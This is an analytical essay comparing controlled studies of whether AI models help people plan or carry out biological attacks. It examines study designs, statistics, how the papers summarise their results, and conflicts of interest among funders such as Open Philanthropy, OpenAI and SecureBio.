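The table lists, in rough order from the oldest models to the newest, the controlled studies discussed so far that compared people who had AI with people who did not and reported a result. It leaves out benchmarks, because nobody uses the model in them, and opinion papers such as Brent and McKelvey's, because they have no participants. It also leaves out the 2023 hackathon, which compared two chatbots; Meta's Llama 4 trial, for which Meta gave no figures; and the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory work, for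 which the institute gave no control group figures.

| Study | Payer | Models | Participants | Task | Result with AI, against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | Unknown | Summer 2023 | 36 researchers in 12 teams | Written attack plan | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI | AI developer | GPT-4, 2023 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Written tasks about an attack | 0.88 (PhDs) and 0.25 (students) points higher out of 10; significance disputed |
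| Anthropic, Claude 3 | AI developer | Early 2024 | Unknown | Written attack plan | "Minor uplift"; significance not reported |
| Esvelt | A foundation and a university | Early 2025 or older | Biologists new to the topic | Written prediction | Slightly worse; not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | Mixed | ChatGPT o1 | 10 beginners | Laboratory work | 4 of 5 finished, against 3 of 5; not significant |
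| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | AI developer | Early 2025 | Unknown | Written attack plan | 1.53 times the control score; significance not reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | AI developer | Mid-2025 | 8–10 per group | Written attack plan | 42% (Sonnet 4) and 63% (Opus 4), against 25%; significance unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown | Mid-2025 | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
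| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Mixed | Mid-2025 | 153 beginners | Laboratory work | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (0.24 to 2.62) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Not named, 2025 or older | Non-scientists, number unpublished | Written laboratory plan | Odds of a feasible plan 4.7 times as high (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | AI developer | Late 2025 | 21 biologists with PhDs | Written laboratory plan | 1.97 times the control score; significance not reported |
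| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | AI developer | Early 2026 | 18 biologists with PhDs | Written laboratory plan | 0.64 against 0.37; significant according to Anthropic |

### Sorting by payer, then by task

In all six of the developers' studies, people with AI did better than people without it. In the other six studies, they did better in three and worse in three. If funding made no difference, all three of the worse results would still fall outside the developers' studies about 9% of the time, so the pattern could be luck. It is also the opposite of what companies would produce if they wanted to reassure the public. Five of the developers' six studies are Anthropic's and all six used written tasks, so the pattern may reflect one company's methods or the type of task.

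Too few studies have confirmed funding from safety philanthropy to compare their designs. The only one in the table is the Active Site trial, which had a null result. Its safety funder, Sentinel Bio, shared the cost with the developers' joint body and another foundation.

Counting results by type of task doesn't settle the question either. Three of the ten written and computer studies reported a clearly significant benefit, and neither of the two laboratory trials did. But if those three results were distributed at random among the 12 studies, there would be a 55% chance that none came from a laboratory trial. Comparing studies that are alike in some ways and differ in others gives better evidence.

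### The same models on a computer and in a laboratory

Novices in Zhang and colleagues' computer study and in Active Site's laboratory trial used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Three SecureBio researchers who co-wrote the computer study also helped with the laboratory trial, as did Scale AI. The funders may have differed, since nobody has disclosed who paid for the computer study. But if a shared outlook had driven the findings, both studies should have tended towards alarming results.

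The two studies found very different effects. On the computer tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16. In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI multiplied the odds of success on the main measure by 0.78, with a range from about 0.2 to 3.0. If AI helped equally with both kinds of work, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The laboratory figure is based on nine successes, so the cell-growing task, where 95 people succeeded, is a useful check. AI multiplied the odds there by about 1.8 (0.9 to 3.5), and chance would produce the remaining gap about 4% of the time. These calculations are rough because the computer study counted right answers and the laboratory trial counted people who passed.

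How people used the models suggests a reason for the gap. In the computer study, 80.5% of the novices with AI got direct answers to key questions, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Copying a correct answer is enough to get the mark on a test, but people in a laboratory still have to carry out the advice they get, and those who copied a wrong DNA sequence could lose days. Safeguards can't explain the gap, because the laboratory trial switched off the models' safety classifiers and the computer study used models with safeguards.

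Differences within a single study are even harder to attribute to funding. Zhang and colleagues found uplift on seven sets of tasks but not on the eighth, for which they had given every participant the key scientific paper. Mouton and colleagues cite a similar pattern from a study of management consultants. Consultants using AI produced work of over 40% higher quality on tasks within the model's abilities, but were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution on tasks beyond them.

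### Beginners in two laboratories

The Active Site and Los Alamos trials are the most closely matched pair with different funders. Safety philanthropy helped pay for the Active Site trial, while the Los Alamos trial was supported by government money and in-kind help from OpenAI. At Los Alamos, people with AI were 1.33 times as likely to finish within two attempts as people without it, with a range from about 0.6 to 3.1. Active Site's combined estimate for a typical task was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

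The two trials had different funders but similar results, as critics of the capture hypothesis would predict. But both ranges run from a moderate harm to more than a doubling, so a funder could have shifted either result considerably without it showing in the comparison. OpenAI's staff also helped with both trials, so the comparison does not cleanly separate government funding from other funding.

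The trials had trouble detecting uplift because the Los Alamos task was too easy and Active Site's was too hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, but Active Site's experience shows that such tasks can leave too few successes to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues also proposed scoring each stage separately and letting people attempt later stages after failing earlier ones, which might work better. Both teams misjudged how hard beginners would find the work, which is enough to explain these problems without considering who funded the trials.

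### Written attack plans from 2023 to 2025

RAND and OpenAI published their studies within weeks of each other in January 2024, and both had tested models from 2023. The post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* shared OpenAI's study and described the two as similar in design and results. Their results were similar, with AI lowering scores by about 3% of the scoring scale in RAND's study and raising them in OpenAI's by about 3% for students and 9% for PhDs. Both studies found little or no benefit, although OpenAI paid for its own and RAND's funder is unknown.

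Anthropic's 2025 trial also tested its funder's own models, but scores rose by 17 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 38 with Claude Opus 4. The most obvious difference from OpenAI's study is two years of progress in AI. The scoring systems also differed, but that can't explain the 21-point gap between the average scores of the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 groups, which had the same funder, task and control group. Each group had at most ten people, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

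### Walsh's critique of the 2024 studies

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither the RAND study nor OpenAI's was conclusive. Both found no statistically significant difference, but the same differences in score could have been significant with more participants. Both also turned long written answers into numbers, which can hide useful information. For example, two of RAND's plans could get the same low score for different reasons.

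Walsh also criticised OpenAI's scoring because people who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. This could have hidden GPT-4's benefits if it mainly helped with later steps, or exaggerated them if it mainly helped people get past the first step. OpenAI used only one scenario, so its result may not apply to others. RAND used four but did not name its models, which makes its result hard to compare with those of other studies.

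These criticisms of the designs are sound regardless of who paid for the studies. Walsh was less careful in two places. He wrote that OpenAI's results would have been significant without its statistical correction, but OpenAI had conceded this only for total accuracy. He also wrote that RAND's team of language-model specialists was good at interpreting research on chatbots, but RAND had credited their careful reading of biology research. This second mistake makes the team's high score look like a result of knowing AI well.

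### Participants, comparisons and safeguards

Walsh pointed to RAND's finding that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had access to AI. In the scenario with the extra teams, all three of which had a chatbot, the two teams without relevant biology or AI experience averaged 1.69 for viability and the specialists scored 5.24. That gap is 16 times the 0.22-point difference between the main teams with and without AI, although the specialists' score didn't go through a discussion that had lowered everyone else's.

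It is less clear who benefits most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than novices. Transformer reported in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that models generally speed up experts and "actively confuse" novices. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about skilled attackers. The table gives only limited support to the idea that trained people gain more, since novices had some of the largest gains on written work. Trained people may still gain more in a laboratory, but no published trial has tested this.

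Results also depend on what the control group can use. One of RAND's teams said its members could "go into a paper and get 90 percent" of what they needed, which left little for a chatbot to add. Active Site's control group could read online forums but not post questions. A real beginner could ask for help there, so this rule may have made AI look more useful than it is. Some people in a control group may also use AI secretly, which makes it look less useful. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to using it occasionally, but Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they excluded those four.

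Safeguards probably explain part of RAND's null result, since model A's refusals made its users almost another internet-only group. But safeguards and older models can't explain every null result, because Active Site got one using some of the best models of 2025, without safety classifiers.

Statistical power depends on how much information each participant provides as well as on the number of participants. Written studies usually give each person a graded score or many questions, which provide more information than a pass or a fail. A laboratory trial with 153 people can therefore miss an effect that a much smaller written study would detect. This explains part of the difference between written and laboratory results, but probably not all of it, given how much lower the odds were for growing cells.

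### How one label can reverse the pattern

Safety philanthropy may have funded three studies in the table, but no available document shows whether it did: the RAND exercise, Zhang and colleagues' computer study, and Esvelt's study, which was funded by a foundation that is hard to classify. If safety philanthropy paid for only the computer study, one of the two safety-funded studies would have found clear uplift (50%), compared with two of the other ten (20%), which would look like capture. If it paid for only the RAND and Esvelt studies, none of the three safety-funded studies would have found clear uplift, compared with three of the other nine, and safety funding would seem to discourage alarming findings.

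The results could also be classified differently. OpenAI's study counts as mixed here, but the post mentioned above presented it as finding no effect, and DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) treated it as some reason for caution. If Gary Marcus was right about the statistics, the developers would have two clear findings of uplift instead of one.

The 12 studies also provide fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from eight groups of researchers and three of them tested the same model, Claude Opus 4. Gryphon Scientific took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Claude 3 studies. Tejal Patwardhan, the lead author of OpenAI's study, gave technical help to Los Alamos, and Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's, helped Active Site. One team's mistaken assumptions could have spread to others through these links, though the links don't show that anyone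 influenced a result.

### When the funder chooses the design

A critic can accept that design explains the results better than funding does and still believe in capture, because funders can affect the design. In Holman and Bruner's history of heart drugs, for example, companies helped make irregular heartbeats a standard measure in trials. Someone who compared only trials that used this measure would have missed that influence.

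AI developers have this kind of power. Walsh pointed out that funding a study at a nonprofit or university does not give the researchers access to unreleased or modified models. RAND tested models with their usual safeguards, while OpenAI and Anthropic could remove the safeguards from their own. Active Site had models without safety classifiers, and staff from their developers helped with the trial. Developers can therefore decide who can run the tests most likely to reveal uplift, even when someone else funds those tests. So far, they have at least run such tests themselves and published alarming results.

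Cost can influence design even if no funder wants a particular answer. Active Site's participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, while RAND's teams could spend at most 3,600 hours on their plans. Walsh noted that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. At that rate, a trial with as many hours as Active Site's would cost more than $2 million in pay alone. Written studies are much cheaper and, with recent models, have found more uplift. A field short of money could therefore produce mostly alarming results just because it can't afford many laboratory trials.

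There is little evidence that safety philanthropies prefer study designs that exaggerate the danger. Sentinel Bio helped pay for a laboratory trial, while Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 hackathon, which had no internet-only group. The table leaves out the hackathon for that reason, which makes safety funders' choices look better than they were. Two experiments with different funders can't establish a preference in either direction. A fair test would have to include the proposals each funder rejected as well as those it funded.

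## Could money shape the questions, the wording and what is published?

Funders rarely publish the proposals they turn down, so outsiders can't run that test. Honest null results don't settle the matter either, because a funder that never interferes with results can still decide which questions researchers ask. Authors can also word their findings to please it, and some studies may go unpublished.

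### One donor and the choice of questions

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity, argued in 2019 that one large donor could lead the field to focus on the wrong risks. Whether a donor could do that depends first on how much of the field's money it provides.

Open Philanthropy provides too small a share of biosecurity philanthropy to redirect the whole field, though the available figures are rough. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post based on about 40 hours of work, estimated that foundations spent around $1 billion a year on biosecurity, including vaccines and disease surveillance. The Wellcome Trust spent about $370 million of this, the Gates Foundation about $330 million, and Open Philanthropy about $30 million (3%). Three smaller funders with priorities similar to Open Philanthropy's brought the total for effective altruism to about 4%.

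Open Philanthropy provides a much larger share of the funding for work on catastrophic risks. The post's author thought that funders linked to effective altruism probably provided over 80% of philanthropic money for biological risks that could cause a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy gave about 70% of those four funders' total, so it may have provided slightly more than half of the money in this narrower field. The author also struggled to find work on AI and biology funded from outside effective altruism, although the post lists about $1.3 million a year from the Musk Foundation for that subject.

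These numbers should be treated with caution, because the author produced them under contract to Open Philanthropy and readers found errors in the calculations, which the author acknowledged. The author also searched for phrases such as "global catastrophic biological risks", which would tend to find funders who use this community's vocabulary and miss others doing similar work. The 80% covers only philanthropy, and the author guessed that most money for these risks comes from governments, above all the US government.

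Lentzos's argument therefore fits research on AI and biology, at least as it stood in 2024, better than it fits biosecurity as a whole. It is harder to say whether the donor chose the wrong risks, because that depends on how dangerous AI-assisted attacks are, which is what researchers are trying to find out in these studies.

Coefficient Giving's priorities have not changed much. In April 2026, it invited proposals to prevent engineered biological threats and improve responses to them, on the premise that AI could lower the barriers to novel weapons. A donor that already accepts this premise has less reason to pay for another test of it.

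The clearest gap in the research is that no published trial has tested trained biologists using AI in a laboratory. The Active Site and Los Alamos trials both tested beginners. Some people in the field, however, worry most about trained attackers. In Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, Hayley Severance of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) said she was concerned that AI would let sophisticated groups carry out even more sophisticated attacks.

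AI developers' policies explain this gap better than a safety funder's wish for alarming results. OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's lower threshold both concern help for people with little training, so a trial with beginners addresses the companies' question. Trained biologists also cost more to hire. A funder that wanted alarming results would have reason to study trained people, since many experts expect them to gain more from AI than beginners do.

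Another gap does favour findings of uplift. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. They acknowledged that their results could not show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. A trial limited to steps where advice might help can't measure how often people would fail for other reasons. But no ethics board would let volunteers try to buy dangerous materials, so the gap would exist whoever paid for the trial.

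### Four summaries compared with their results

Readers can look for spin by comparing each paper's summary with its main result.

| Paper | Main result | Wording of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale; not significant | AI "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack |
| OpenAI | Accuracy up to 0.88 points higher out of 10 with GPT-4; not significant after correction | "At most a mild uplift" |
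| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without it; not significant | No substantial increase in completion, but "a modest performance benefit" |
| Gopal and colleagues | Nobody found everything on the checklist; no control group | Releasing future models "will trigger" the spread of the ability to obtain pandemic agents |

RAND's published abstract goes beyond what its experiment tested. The researchers scored written plans, but the risk of an attack also depends on how many people try, what they can obtain and whether they can do the laboratory work. NTI (2026), describing a new international working group on biological tests of AI, wrote that none of these tests directly measures biological risk. RAND's wording errs towards reassurance, the opposite of what a worried donor would want. But in their introduction, Mouton and colleagues warned that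 AI often develops faster than governments can regulate it, a claim their experiment did not test.

The weak point in OpenAI's summary is the phrase "at most", which presents an estimate as an upper limit. If the 0.88-point gain was only just significant before the correction, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to nearly 1.8 points. OpenAI did add that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". Other people simplified the result further. Despite its title, the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had found mild uplifts.

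Hong and colleagues put the null result first in their abstract, but some of their wording overstates that result and some overstates the benefit of AI. They wrote that AI "did not substantially increase" completion, which is too strong because the data are consistent with AI more than doubling it. In their discussion, they wrote that AI "did improve" performance in growing cells. People with AI finished that task sooner, but the difference in success rates was not significant in the full group. They also wrote that their unplanned statistical model excluded effects above 2.6 times. That limit applies to a typical task, and the model still leaves about a 2.5% chance of a larger effect. For completing all three core tasks, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

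The largest gap is in the hackathon paper, which Open Philanthropy funded. In their abstract, Gopal and colleagues reported that the altered model gave some participants "nearly all key information", but left out that no participant obtained all of it. Their conclusion about future models came mainly from an assumption, because they said they would simulate those models by extrapolating from the current one towards greater completeness and accuracy. They did train the altered model further on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

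They recommended a strict law on this basis. A company that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and alter it, would be liable for any catastrophe that followed, whoever caused it. The company would also need insurance and would face severe criminal penalties for going without. The hackathon did show that a developer's safeguards offer little protection once other people can alter the model, which supports their concern, but it could not show that the released model added to the danger.

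Critics could point out that such a law would have burdened Meta, which releases its models, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which mostly do not. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But the proposal also covered accidental leaks and theft by insiders, which could happen to any developer. It tied the cost of insurance to a model's biological abilities, so a developer whose model posed no biological danger would have paid little.

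The most exaggerated of the four summaries comes from the only paper with confirmed Open Philanthropy funding, as critics would predict. Its authors' beliefs could explain this equally well. An earlier paper by Soice and colleagues, with the same senior author, Kevin Esvelt, overstated the classroom exercise in similar terms. That paper's funder is unknown, so comparing the two papers can't separate Esvelt's influence from Open Philanthropy's. The Active Site paper also had a safety funder, but its abstract is the most balanced of the four.

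### Could any result be reassuring?

Researchers who find no uplift usually add that future models may be different. Critics could object more broadly that if researchers always add this caveat, no result can count as good news, and a funder who wants people to worry can safely pay for honest null results.

Only one of the four papers treats the danger from future models as certain. The other three point out the limits of their results or call for more research, as any careful researcher would after testing a product that companies replace every few months.

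There is also good evidence that the models have improved. In 2025, the best model beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In 2026, *Building a three day early warning* reported that leading models outscored every expert SecureBio had tested, in that expert's own field. This claim calls for some caution, because SecureBio gave no figures and was announcing a grant for defences against pandemics. But the UK AI Security Institute had also found models far ahead of experts on its own questions.

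Gopal and colleagues were right to expect more capable models, but nobody has yet shown that beginners can use the models' better answers to succeed in the laboratory. The Active Site trial used models about two years newer than the hackathon's and still had a null result.

Their forecast is nearly impossible to refute. They wrote that "sufficiently capable" future models would help people cause pandemics, but gave no date or level of capability. If a later model failed to help, they could say that it was not capable enough. The people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed about the Active Site trial predicted a success rate in advance, so their forecasts could be proved wrong. Many of them lowered their estimate of the risk after seeing the trial's null result.

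Researchers can't tell whether a result is reassuring until they decide how much uplift would matter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a way to estimate risk from test results, using historical cases and expert judgement. It considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack.

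The upper end of the Active Site trial's confidence interval is 6.9 percentage points, which excludes a gain that large. This is reassuring about how much mid-2025 models could help beginners within eight weeks. It is less reassuring about people with more time or training, and a smaller gain could still matter if many people tried.

A new trial could provide stronger reassurance. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, and that AI makes no difference. By the standard formulas, researchers would need about 130 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points, and roughly 600 per group to rule out a doubling of the success rate. If they chose tasks that 20% of people could complete without AI, they could rule out a doubling with about 175 per group.

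Even a large trial would describe only the models it tested. Researchers would have to repeat the same trial with successive models to get evidence about later ones. If models' scores on written tests kept rising while people's laboratory success stayed flat, warnings about the next model would become much less convincing. Anthropic at least set a limit for acceptable uplift in advance, but its groups were too small to apply it with confidence.

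### Unpublished studies and withheld details

Readers can't correct for missing studies without knowing how many there are. Three of the 12 studies compared in the previous section, or 25%, reported a clearly significant benefit from AI. If three more studies had stayed unpublished, the share across all 15 could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on what they found. Outsiders don't know how many studies are missing, but at least one set of results remains unseen, because Meta gave no figures for its uplift trial.

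Advance registration solves part of this problem. If researchers publicly record a study before it begins, other people can later ask what happened to it. They can also check whether the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the data. Because Hong and colleagues registered their outcomes and analysis plan, readers can tell that the null result came from the planned test and that the more favourable combined estimate came later. They also published their analysis code.

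But registration shows how many trials were run only if everyone registers their trials. Leading medical journals could require it because drug companies wanted to publish in them. An AI developer can publish on its own website without a journal's approval, and it can run a trial that nobody else knows about.

A study can also be published without the details outsiders need to check it. Gopal and colleagues withheld their chat logs and full checklist because these could help an attacker. Readers with a legitimate interest could ask the corresponding author, Esvelt, for more of the logs, and he would decide each case. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that one of the people who made the claims also chooses who may check them. Gopal and colleagues report that one participant "came very close", but other readers can't tell whether a sceptical virologist would agree.

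Secrecy is common among organisations that test AI. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, starts every project at its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to share more, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio withholds material that it considers hazardous and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

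Some missing details, however, would not help an attacker, such as the number of people in the UK AI Security Institute's planning study or whether Anthropic randomly assigned participants in its Opus 4 trial. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, so that readers can see what developers tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions. The standard starts with benchmarks, so trials with people need a similar one.

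Staff of SecureBio, which sells such tests, helped to write the standard, but so did Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also helped to write the sceptical review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. If some details are too hazardous to publish, researchers could let a critic inspect the full record in confidence and publish a verdict. 1a3orn suggested something similar when proposing that safety organisations pay informed opponents.

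Concern about spreading dangerous information can distort the published record, probably by making it more reassuring than the full findings. A study that finds a way AI greatly helps an attacker is more dangerous to publish than one that finds no such help. Careful researchers will therefore leave more out of alarming studies than out of null results, even if their funders want people to worry more.

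Two of the funders had seats on Active Site's advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing the trial before authorising publication. There was good reason to have such a board, since a trial of this kind could reveal which steps beginners fail at. But the board could presumably also have refused publication, and a funder's representative could have called a result dangerous when it was only unwelcome.

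Nothing suggests that this happened. The board approved a null result, and its members included Kathleen Vogel, a leading sceptic. Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board would have handled a disagreement or whether the funders' representatives could vote. A simple safeguard would be to promise before the trial to publish the main result whatever it is, and to let the board remove only hazardous details. Funders' representatives could advise on the design but let the other members decide what to remove.

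### OpenAI's money and SecureBio

Critics worried that money from Open Philanthropy would lead SecureBio to exaggerate the danger. In 2026, SecureBio received $17.2 million from a new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, to speed up the detection of outbreaks. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, so it has a financial reason to understate their danger.

The sum is large for SecureBio. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years from November 2024, and the sum is more than four times that, although Open Philanthropy has also supported the detection work. The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company that sells the models, but it owns about a quarter of that company, and the two boards have almost the same members.

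SecureBio says that the grant can pay only for detection and places no limits on what any of its staff may publish. A separate team, with its own leadership and budget, tests AI models. SecureBio's general rules for this work are to refuse payment that depends on the results, decide its own methods and disclose who paid. Developers may see a report before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to conceal poor results.

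These rules would stop OpenAI from dictating a report, but they do less to prevent the hope of future funding from influencing it. Even without a request from OpenAI, staff who knew that their colleagues wanted another grant might describe a borderline result slightly more favorably, perhaps without noticing. SecureBio also publishes its own reports only where it considers disclosure appropriate, so it has some discretion over what outsiders see.

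Apollo Research has a stricter rule. It charges developers for its tests but refuses grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests. If SecureBio had the same rule and treated the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI, it could not have taken the $17.2 million. That would have protected its independence, but it would have lost that funding for a system that might detect an outbreak earlier. Apollo's rule doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, since an evaluator that depends on developers' fees may not want to lose a customer.

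In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering the grant, SecureBio published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that criticised the model's safeguards. OpenAI had paid the costs of that assessment. This is some evidence that SecureBio didn't soften its findings to win the grant, but one critical report isn't enough to tell whether it would have been harsher with no grant under consideration.

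SecureBio's incentives conflict. Its detection team benefits when funders take the threat seriously, and the grant announcement cited the models' high scores as a reason the work was urgent. It also said that protecting a whole country would require much more money. The team that tests models depends on developers for access and sometimes fees. A critic can therefore accuse SecureBio of exaggeration or leniency, but will need evidence from its reports to support either charge.

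OpenAI has also given money to NTI, which convenes the working group on biological tests with technical advice from SecureBio. Scientific American could not establish the amount. OpenAI had committed $1 million in total to 14 organisations, or about $71,000 each if it divided the money equally. Each could also receive up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models. Staff also move between the two sides. Anjali Gopal, lead author of the hackathon paper, had joined Anthropic by the time she helped with the Active Site trial.

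Governments have begun to pay for this work too. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission had chosen it, as part of a group that includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, to develop tests of biological risk for enforcing the EU's AI law. It already had a similar contract with the US government. These contracts make SecureBio less dependent on any one funder, but philanthropists, developers and governments increasingly rely on the same specialists. If those specialists share a mistaken assumption, comparing their work for different funders will not reveal it.

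Outsiders could check whether OpenAI's money affects SecureBio's judgement. SecureBio gives models from several developers the same private questions, so a reviewer with access could compare how its reports describe models with similar scores, before and after the grant. If SecureBio started describing OpenAI's models more favourably than equally capable models from companies that had not funded it, that would be evidence that the money had an effect. The UK AI Security Institute tests some of the same models and could provide a second opinion.
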